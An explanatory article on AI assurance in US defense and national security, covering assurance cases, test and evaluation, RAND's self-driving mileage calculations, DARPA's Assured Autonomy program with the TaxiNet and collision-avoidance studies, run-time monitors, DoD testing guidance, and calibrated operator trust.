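# AI assurance in US defense and national security usage

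## What assurance means in defense engineering

In US defense writing, AI assurance means having evidence and arguments good enough to justify relying on a military AI system. The idea is older than AI. Engineers who build flight controls, reactor protection systems and medical devices use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as stopping within a given distance or never releasing a weapon without a command. Ten good flights may rightly make a pilot confident in a new autopilot, but a commander approving it for a whole fleet needs reasons that someone else can inspect.

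*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system assured when "the relevant authorities have sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. Under this definition, assurance depends on who is deciding, how much confidence the decision requires, and where the system will operate. Authorities may have enough justified confidence in a drone to approve a flight over a test range but far too little to approve its use in combat.

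Defense sources use "assurance" in different senses. Neema's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a slide deck for a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, defines it as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which means the statement itself rather than the grounds for it. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, "AI assurance" means a set of practices for evaluating and monitoring AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for Pentagon AI, uses "assurance" to mean grounds for confidence.

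The Department of Defense (DoD) also has two older uses of the word. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress defined software assurance as the level of confidence that software works as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, throughout its life cycle. DoD Directive 3020.40 defines mission assurance as a process for protecting the people, equipment, networks and supply chains that essential missions depend on and keeping them working. For example, backup generators at an air base contribute to mission assurance but don't affect how accurately a target-recognition model recognizes targets.

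### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses the same elements. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes five standard moves for building such a case. An automatic emergency brake, with invented numbers, can illustrate all five.

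The claim "the brake is safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute. The first step, concretion, replaces it with the precise claim that on a dry road, at up to 50 kilometers an hour, the car stops short of a pedestrian standing 25 meters ahead. Decomposition then splits this claim into two subclaims. The camera and its software must recognize the pedestrian and command braking within half a second, and the brakes must then slow the car by 8 meters per second every second. A calculation shows that the car will stop in time if both subclaims hold. At 50 kilometers an hour, it covers about 7 meters in the first half second and about 12 more while braking, so it stops about 6 meters short of the pedestrian.

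Evidence supports the lowest-level claims in the case, as track measurements do for the subclaim about the brakes. If the measurements came from a prototype, the engineers need a substitution step that gives a reason to think the production car brakes the same way. Any claim they assert without support, such as that owners replace worn tires, is an assumption, and a reviewer who doubts it can see which part of the case would fail if it were false.

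The recognition subclaim is the hard one to support. Neema contrasted a manual brake-by-wire system, in which an electronic signal from the pedal works the brakes, with an automated version that relies on a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the car's dynamics. The slides stated that engineers could give safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automated one. Researchers have since tried to provide such assurance for systems that use machine learning. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, meaning an assurance case about safety, for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency brake.

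### Verification, testing and trust

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does what its users need in their real setting. The brake could pass verification but fail validation. For example, if it met every timing requirement but also braked hard for drifting plastic bags, which the specification never mentioned, its owners would switch it off.

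Test and evaluation is the military's process of measuring performance and judging what the measurements mean. According to the National Academies, the Air Force traditionally divides this work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing runs alongside design and checks components, subsystems and the integrated system against the contract and the technical specification. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For the brake, developmental testing would use a dummy on a test track, and operational testing would have ordinary drivers use the car in traffic.

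Traditionally, a system that passes operational testing goes to the field, and one that fails returns to developmental testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence worked well for aircraft for about 70 years but fails for AI. Models need monitoring and retraining as conditions change, and the operational units that receive them lack the equipment and people to do this. DoD has since issued guidance on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (*DoD Manual 5000.101*, 2024) and on developmental testing (*DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, 2025).

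According to Tate, testing produces the evidence that completes assurance arguments. A commander cannot tell what to approve from test results with no claim attached, however many there are. The National Academies adopted this view and took from it their central question of how much testing gives sufficient confidence.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. By Tate's definition, a trustworthy system dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly, and the people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly. Designers easily forget that last condition. Tate cites AI aids for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection.

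Trust, by contrast, is an attitude of the user. *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals. It warns that too much trust can hurt a human-machine team, as can too little. Trust can also grow from things that aren't evidence. Tate notes that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators, who had to base their confidence on the redesign.

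### Why learned components strain the older method

Verification needs a specification, and nobody has written a complete one for what a pedestrian looks like, which is partly why engineers use neural networks. The training images serve as the specification instead, so if none of them shows a person carrying a mattress, no requirement covers that case. Bloomfield and colleagues call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone, verify".

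Researchers have tried to get around this by proving a narrower property, pointwise robustness. They take one input, such as a photograph the network labels correctly, and prove that the label stays the same for every image within a small mathematical distance of it. Bloomfield and colleagues find little assurance in such proofs. The chosen distance is arbitrary and matches human vision poorly, and nobody can list in advance all the photographs that would need a proof. An attacker can also make changes too large for the proof to cover, such as covering up a stop sign.

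Code coverage, another standard measure, is much less useful for trained networks. In conventional software, testers record which lines and branches their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain a bug. A typical trained network has few branches. Its code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single picture of an empty road can run nearly all of it. The difference between a good detector and a bad one lies in the numerical weights that training produced, which line coverage doesn't measure. Ordinary analysis is still useful for the surrounding code. In YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, Bloomfield and colleagues found memory leaks and missing checks that could allow wrong but plausible weights to be loaded into the network.

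The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its example is a model that mislabels an unfamiliar object, which becomes a grave error when the label is used in a targeting decision. To address this problem, Neema's program proposed "continual assurance", in which the evidence is still checked while the system operates.

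If two independent channels each fail once in a thousand uses, both fail together once in a million. Adding a second network helps less than this because the two networks may not be independent, since one unusual scene can fool both. According to a presentation by the chipmaker NVIDIA that the committee cited, no known technology can analyze these shared failures. The committee also described an alternative design that pairs a network with rule-based software and uses a third module to arbitrate between them.

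### RAND's "Driving to Safety" calculation

If engineers cannot fully specify or inspect the learned part of a system, they might run the system for a long time and count failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how long that would take for self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the safety record of human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles.

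Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers must drive far enough that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With p at 1.09 per 100 million, n comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

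Over 275 million miles, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average, and would cause none about one time in twenty. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average and have only about a 22% chance of causing none, so 275 million miles is the minimum distance for the test.

Kalra and Paddock asked two further questions, and the answers are much larger.

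| What testers want to show | Miles, for deaths | Time with 100 cars | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, with no failures observed (95% confidence) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 51 million |
| Rate better than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years | 65 million |

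The well-known 11-billion-mile figure applies to the hardest of these questions, in which the fleet does have fatal crashes and testers must distinguish a rate of 0.872 per 100 million miles from one of 1.09. Over 11.3 billion miles, the better rate produces about 99 deaths and the human rate about 124. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10 either way, so the gap of 25 is roughly two and a half times that variation. A gap that large is needed to keep false alarms to 5% and still detect a real improvement 80% of the time. If an even chance of detecting it were acceptable, 5 billion miles would be enough. For an improvement of 5%, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

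Under the heading that assurance for autonomous systems is hard, Neema's slides list "11B miles, 500 years, $6B" as what traditional testing needs. Those figures are for proving a 20% improvement. With luck, showing rough parity takes about a fortieth of the miles, but that is still far too many to drive before a car goes on sale.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that test miles resemble the miles of later use, and that the software doesn't change. If a developer updates the network halfway through testing, the earlier miles strictly no longer count. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and they noted that the required mileage would be higher without this simplification. Military use fits these assumptions less well than road traffic because an enemy will look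 for conditions the testers missed.

The problem is worst for rare failures. Reported crashes are common enough to count, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the crash involvement of Waymo's robotaxis 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. But at the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is only about 0.5, so even a record of no deaths would prove almost nothing yet about the robotaxis' fatality rate.

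Evidence from sources other than road testing can reduce the miles a self-driving car must be tested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss how prior confidence reduces the testing a system needs. In a simplified case, the car either never fails fatally or does so at exactly the human rate. Engineers who start at even odds need about 270 million miles without a fatal failure to become 95% sure that it never does. If an assurance case has already made them 90% sure, they need about 69 million, provided the 90% was justified.

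Simulation can provide some of that prior confidence, and Kalra and Paddock list it among the alternatives to road testing, along with accelerated testing, mathematical modeling and pilot studies. A simulator can repeat a scenario in which a child steps out from behind a parked van ten thousand times in an afternoon. The results apply to the real car only if the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones, which requires separate evidence. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain even with all these methods.

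A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so no counting is needed. Engineers can prove that the brake will stop the car in time if the detector reports the pedestrian within half a second, but they have no comparable proof that the detector will do so. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore argues for assuring the safe use of AI within a system, whereas others pursue "safe AI". A simple brake with its own radar, which engineers can verify by the older methods, might guard a learned driving system that they cannot verify that way. The safety claim would then depend mainly on the brake, and the driving system would have to be good enough that the brake seldom activates.

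## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

In August 2017, DARPA asked researchers for ways to guarantee the safety of vehicles that contain learned components. The resulting program, Assured Autonomy, was scheduled to run for four years, from 2018 to 2022. Existing assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. To address this weakness, Neema proposed continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change.

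The assurance is provisional because much of the evidence holds only under certain conditions. For example, engineers might prove that a taxiing aircraft will stay on the runway as long as its camera images resemble those used to train its neural network. The proof wouldn't cover fog unlike anything in the training images, so onboard software would have to check that the resemblance holds while the aircraft moves.

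Neema divided the research into four areas. Some teams would build tools for proving properties of a design and for steering simulations toward unexpected failures. Others would write monitors that enforce hard safety limits and detect when incoming data drift from the training data. A third group would put assurance cases into a form that a computer can re-evaluate as evidence arrives, and a fourth would supply vehicles for experiments. The slides also included illustrative targets for each phase and a request that bidders propose their own measures.

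| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |
| Items of conditional evidence in a live assurance case | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Learned components in the verified system | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |

A thousandth of the starting figure would be 10 to 100 physical trials. Proofs and simulations would have to supply the rest of the confidence. No public source appears to show whether the program met these targets. Neema's program page states its aims and points to a collection of tools but reports no results.

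### TaxiNet

For the program, Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A forward-facing camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

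In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing gave the team at Berkeley the network without describing its training images, so the team didn't know in advance what gaps those images had. Their software varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing each time. A run could start up to 8 meters to one side and 30 degrees off course, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline and then had to stay there. In over 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

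TaxiNet performed well in the late morning and poorly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft veered off about 1,450 meters down the runway, where a crossing runway hides the painted markings. Performance also rose and fell with the hour on cloudless afternoons, although the images were bright and clear. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

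The team retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

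Retraining on evenly spread conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the aircraft still handled the intersection badly. The version trained with extra intersection images rarely left the runway there but typically strayed several meters, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The team also tried adding intersection images to an existing training set, which lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

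Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The percentages partly reflect the test conditions, since few real taxi runs begin 30 degrees off course. Even so, they are far above the example target in Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which is one runway departure per million taxi operations. A rate of 0.5% is 5,000 per million.

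### Measuring assurance while the aircraft moves

If retraining can't remove every failure, the aircraft needs a way to detect failures as they happen. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) presents an "assurance measure" for the same kind of taxiing system. The measure is the probability that the aircraft's actual position is within 2 meters of the centerline, and it is recalculated as the aircraft moves. The Berkeley tests used a stricter limit of 1.5 meters.

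The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that carries an estimate forward in time and revises it with each observation. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands and adds up the probability in the seven bands inside the limit. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead, a period the researchers based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the limit. They drop the claim that the aircraft is within 2 meters once the probability of being outside reaches 0.3. They chose this threshold with Boeing-style engineering judgment in mind, balancing the danger of a runway departure against stopping too often.

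A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose the model puts the probability of being outside the limit at 0.10. The camera then produces an image of a kind that is twice as common outside the limit as inside it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being outside becomes:

(2 × 0.10) / (2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.18

The assurance measure is now 0.82, and the claim stands. The aircraft is pointing slightly outward, however, so the model raises the probability of being outside to 0.20 before the next image. If that image also favors "outside" by two to one, the result is:

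(2 × 0.20) / (2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.80) ≈ 0.33

The measure has fallen to 0.67 and the claim no longer holds, although the aircraft is still twice as likely to be inside the limit as outside. In the real system, software translated the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

To check the monitor, Asaadi and colleagues compared it with the taxiing network's own position estimates in simulated conditions that were new to both. Sensitivity here is the share of moments when the aircraft is inside the limit that a method labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for moments when it is outside. Low specificity is more dangerous because the aircraft strays without an alarm, while low sensitivity causes needless stops.

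| Test conditions | Network: sensitivity | Network: specificity | Monitor: sensitivity | Monitor: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The first three rows use a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two use one trained in clear weather. Under the overcast midday sky, the second network labeled almost every position as inside the limit, so it had perfect sensitivity but missed 99% of the violations. The monitor caught 99% of them but raised false alarms a fifth of the time when the aircraft was inside the limit. At 11:45 am in clear weather, the monitor had slightly lower sensitivity than the network and still missed one violation in five.

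The perfect scores come from a limited set of simulations, and Asaadi and colleagues described their validation as "admittedly not exhaustive". Their monitor interprets the camera image with 280 decision trees learned from simulated images, so a dirty lens could mislead it as well as the network. The model includes a check for unusual images to reduce this risk.

### Run-time assurance, from the runway to the air

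Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, built a different safeguard for the taxiing system. Run-time assurance surrounds the unverified network with a monitor and a safe backup. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three ways of estimating the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the painted line by conventional image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable. Software selects the most reliable estimate and orders the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. When the engineers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

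Cofer raised a difficulty with the whole approach: can engineers always make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the network? Taxiing is a favorable case, because conventional instruments can locate the aircraft and stopping is usually safe. An aircraft in the air can't stop, so the program's next problem, avoiding a collision with another aircraft, required a backup that could fly. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how the Collins and Boeing demonstration worked:

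1. The test aircraft receives the position of the other aircraft, called the intruder, over ADS-B, a radio system in which aircraft broadcast their positions.
2. A detection system raises an alert when the two are in danger of coming too close.
3. Boeing's network plans a route around the intruder, and a separate backup planner produces its own.
4. The Collins software predicts the intruder's path and the path the test aircraft would follow under each plan. It then assesses whether each plan keeps the required distance.
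5. A selector chooses between the network's plan and the backup, and the aircraft's control software carries out the chosen plan.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained the network by trial and error on about a million simulated encounters. In more than 10,000 further simulations with random starting conditions, it avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. The researchers still concluded that the network should not be used without a safety layer.

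Boeing demonstrated the system in flight near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, using a single-engine Cessna 208. The flights showed that the parts could work together on a real aircraft, but the 98% figure comes entirely from simulation. Cofer's demonstrations also included a deliberately defective network to directly test the switch to the backup, but his slides do not show how often the switch succeeded.

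### What formal checking found

Engineers from Collins and Boeing used a proof tool called Marabou to check one of the collision-avoidance networks. Each hidden unit in that network passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so it follows one of two linear rules. The engineers specify a range of inputs and a forbidden output. Marabou searches the combinations of rules for an input in that range that would produce the forbidden output, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

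According to Cofer, the network passed a check that it always turned away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart. It failed another check, in which an intruder was approaching at exactly the minimum permitted distance. The engineers considered only cases in which a turn within the network's limits could have stopped the gap from closing, and they found some in which the network didn't make that turn, probably because its training encounters seldom reached this boundary. With run-time assurance in place, the plan selector should reject such a route before the aircraft flies it.

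How safe a network looks depends heavily on which property engineers choose to check. A report containing only the check that this network passed would have made it look safe. The choice also matters in taxiing. Asaadi and colleagues measured whether the aircraft stayed near the centerline and treated obstacles on the runway as a separate problem, so an aircraft could satisfy their claim and still hit an obstacle.

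A guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved some collision-avoidance networks safe by combining limits on their outputs with limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed the limits on movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Boeing's network was designed around a single intruder that flies a fixed course and whose position is known perfectly. A hostile pilot could violate these assumptions by turning or broadcasting a false position.

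Run-time assurance also depends on the monitor detecting trouble early enough for the backup to work. For example, jamming could disable the GPS monitor on the taxiing aircraft, leaving the aircraft to rely on the camera or on acceleration measurements, whose errors grow with time.

These proofs are also hard to extend to vision networks. The network that Marabou checked had eight inputs, while the taxiing network that Asaadi and colleagues studied took 216,000 numbers per image and had over two million adjustable parameters. A runway's appearance is also as hard to specify as a pedestrian's. In 2023, Cofer judged that engineers could begin certifying small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but that vision networks could not yet be certified for the most critical functions.

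### What followed

DARPA's next program addressed the missing specification by changing the AI's design. DARPA (2022) launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) to combine learned components with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and facts. DARPA argued that engineers can assure symbolic systems but that these systems handle real-world uncertainty poorly, while learned systems lack transparency and robustness. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez informally defined trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". Cofer's ANSR project carried over run-time monitoring and dynamic assurance cases from the earlier work.

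DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a broader program, AIQ, to predict when an AI system will show a capability and when it won't. A model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it, so AIQ is testing whether mathematics can support guarantees about generalization. DARPA's call for proposals stated that methods for guaranteeing AI capabilities "do not currently exist". AIQ was still building evaluation tools in December 2025, when Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for testing within the program. DARPA (2026) then joined the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, in setting out research challenges for secure and reliable AI, hoping to draw investment from the leading AI companies.

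Research on continual assurance has also taken place outside these programs. In 2024, Denney and Pai returned to the taxiing aircraft to address a gradual rise in risk. Operators might relax a safety limit to move aircraft through faster, see no accidents, and relax it again, while the true risk rises. Their method links operational measurements to the risk estimates in the safety case so that engineers can notice the increase. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues proposed a framework covering design, operation and later modifications, using a robot that inspects nuclear sites as an example. Their software regenerates parts of the assurance case when verification results change, but they have worked out only the design phase in detail.

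Run-time assurance has advanced further toward use. Shield AI (2025), which makes autonomous aircraft software, reported that in June 2025 it flew a ground-collision warning system with several monitors on a Cessna 170. The system issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August the company combined the system with its mission software on a small remote-control aircraft.

The code in such monitors is mostly ordinary software, and AI models that write machine-checkable proofs are making ordinary software easier to verify. These proofs could help engineers verify monitors, plan selectors and conventional backup planners. They don't supply the missing specification for a trained vision network, and a plan selector whose code is proved correct would still rely on the intruder following its predicted path.

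## What testing shows about military AI and when operators should trust it

Boeing and its partners spent years studying a single taxiing network. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon can't study every system that closely, so ordinary program offices need a testing routine they can follow.

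In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI. They cover testing the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system on realistic missions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing throughout a system's life, from collecting training data to monitoring after delivery. It concentrates on machine learning because testers can treat AI built from hand-written rules as ordinary software.

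### One model, from training data to the field

Suppose a contractor is building a model that finds tanks in drone video and marks them for an operator. Testing starts with the data, before the model exists. Developers train the model on one set of images, tune it on another and measure it on a third. If the sets are too alike, the measurement doesn't apply to conditions the model never saw in training. If they differ too much, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. The guidebook notes that metrics for comparing the data with the expected battlefield are generally lacking, so experts have to judge how well the two match. An expert might notice, for example, that every tank in the collection was photographed in a desert in summer.

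The Department of Defense manual on operational testing adds a fourth set of images, which shares none with the other sets and includes unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. Testers withhold this set from the developers. If developers could see it, they might tune the model to it, and a high score would then be little evidence that the model works on new images.

Once the model is trained, testers measure what share of tanks it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose it finds 90% of tanks and raises a false alarm on 5% of images without one. The rarer tanks are in the images an operator receives, the less likely an alarm is to be correct.

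| | Test images | Surveillance images |
|---|---|---|
| With a tank | 1,000 | 100 |
| Without a tank | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Tanks found | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 95% | 15% |

The model performs the same in both columns, but an operator who expects 95% of alerts to be correct will trust them far too much in the field.

Average scores also hide the worst cases. Testers of conventional equipment measure performance at selected points and estimate what happens between them. If a radar works at 5 and 10 kilometers, it will probably work at 7. Learned models don't reliably behave this way. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, their failures can be scattered through the range of normal conditions, and there is usually no theory to predict where. Physics, by contrast, predicts that an aircraft will have trouble near the speed of sound.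 Standard test designs therefore tend to make a model look more predictable than it is.

The guidebook recommends a second kind of test that searches for failures, using each result to choose the next input. For the tank finder, software might vary the sun angle, dust and camouflage until the label changes. These search tools need a simulator that the department has accredited as realistic enough, but the guidebook also reports the CDAO's view that simulations are not yet ready for mission-informed testing of AI. Testers can run the search today, but they need real-world trials to learn whether the actual drone fails in the same conditions and whether it has failures the search missed.

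Integrating a model into a drone can cause problems that tests of the model alone cannot show. The contractor may have to compress the model to fit the drone's computer, which can change the model's outputs. A dirty lens or a new video format can also change them. The CDAO recommends adding the AI component in small steps and testing after each, so that engineers can trace a new fault to the latest change. If the fault is in the model, they retrain it and repeat the earlier tests.

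The CDAO's framework lists 13 things to examine when testing how operators work with a model, including whether they can predict its behavior, know its limits and can handle their workload. It calls for testing with representative troops, because engineers and handpicked crews know the system too well. Testers also need to record what information the operator and the model each had, because an operator can make the right decision for a reason that won't help next time, such as rejecting a false alarm because the screen froze.

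Operational tests check how a system performs under mission conditions, such as poor communications, decoys and an adaptive enemy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) concluded that current methods are insufficient even for these tests, because they assume that a small number of test points can predict performance elsewhere. It suggests using assurance cases to narrow down the possible failures, and fielding a system in phases to limit the harm from those that remain. After delivery, testers should keep measuring performance and decide in advance what thresholds would trigger intervention.

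These documents have gaps. The operational manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures mature. It would not cover Boeing's collision-avoidance network or many of the AI agents now in use, and DoD organizations included agentic AI among the examples they gave GAO. The guidebook isn't binding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the binding policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely omitted involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. A program manager could follow those policies and still bring in testers too late to question the training data.

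### What RAND found

The gap between what decision-makers need and what testers can provide is old. In 2018, Congress ordered an independent review of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, which RAND carried out. For *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues interviewed officials and outside experts and studied the department's history with AI. They judged verification and testing "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, especially in safety-critical systems. Partly for this reason, they expected AI to produce benefits in office work first and in combat much later.

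That judgment was based largely on interviews and applied to the methods of 2019. The frameworks and guidebook have since supplied some of the missing procedures, but both still describe several of the necessary measurements as research topics.

RAND later tested particular uses of AI for the Air Force. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Menthe, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers cybersecurity, aircraft maintenance, wargames and mission planning. In cybersecurity, it examines distributional shift, the mismatch between training data and later use. Attackers change their methods, so old examples lose value and developers need recent ones. The problem is harder in maintenance. Peacetime records are plentiful, but aircraft fly differently and break in different ways during a war, and no one can collect wartime records beforehand. Similarly, a larger peacetime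 test set for the tank finder would make the estimate of its peacetime performance more precise but wouldn't show how well that estimate carries over to combat.

### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

The best-known public figures on the accuracy of military AI concern Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that detects and identifies objects in images and video. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell below 30% in snow.

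Journalists obtained these figures from the military without a published test report, and the article doesn't give the number of images, the mix of vehicles or the rate of false alarms. As the surveillance example shows, an accuracy figure without those details is little help in deciding how far to rely on an alert. The figures also cover only one task at one time. Developers have had nearly three years to retrain or replace the models, so neither 60% nor a higher number based only on general progress in AI is a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy in December 2026.

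The drop in accuracy in snow is the more useful result for operators because it shows that an average can hide a condition in which the model is usually wrong. Manson also reported one officer's estimate that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At the higher rate, he has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The time saved is valuable if the software has already done the work he skips, but dangerous if he needed that time to notice a condition, such as snow, that makes the model unreliable.

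### Calibrated trust

An operator has calibrated trust when they rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. This matters as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the tank finder labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time in a clear view and 50% of the time under camouflage netting. Without the tank finder, the operator is right 80% of the time in either case. Nine in ten vehicles are in clear view.

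| How the operator uses the model | Clear view | Under netting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Ignores every label | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts labels only in clear view | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| Accepts labels only under netting | 80% | 50% | 77% |

The model is the same in every row. Trusting it too much lowers performance by three percentage points overall and, under netting, leaves the operator performing much worse than someone without AI. The loss is more than 13 points when the operator trusts it too little. A commander could not tell which of these results to expect from a test report that listed only the model's accuracy.

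For *Trusted Partners* (2021), Konaev, Huang and Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched descriptions of US military research for mentions of trust. Only 18 of 789 items on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI mentioned it. A word search is a crude measure, since a project on reliability or explanation might help operators without using the word. Still, the search found little work aimed directly at how people come to rely on machines, even though the Pentagon was spending heavily on human-machine teams.

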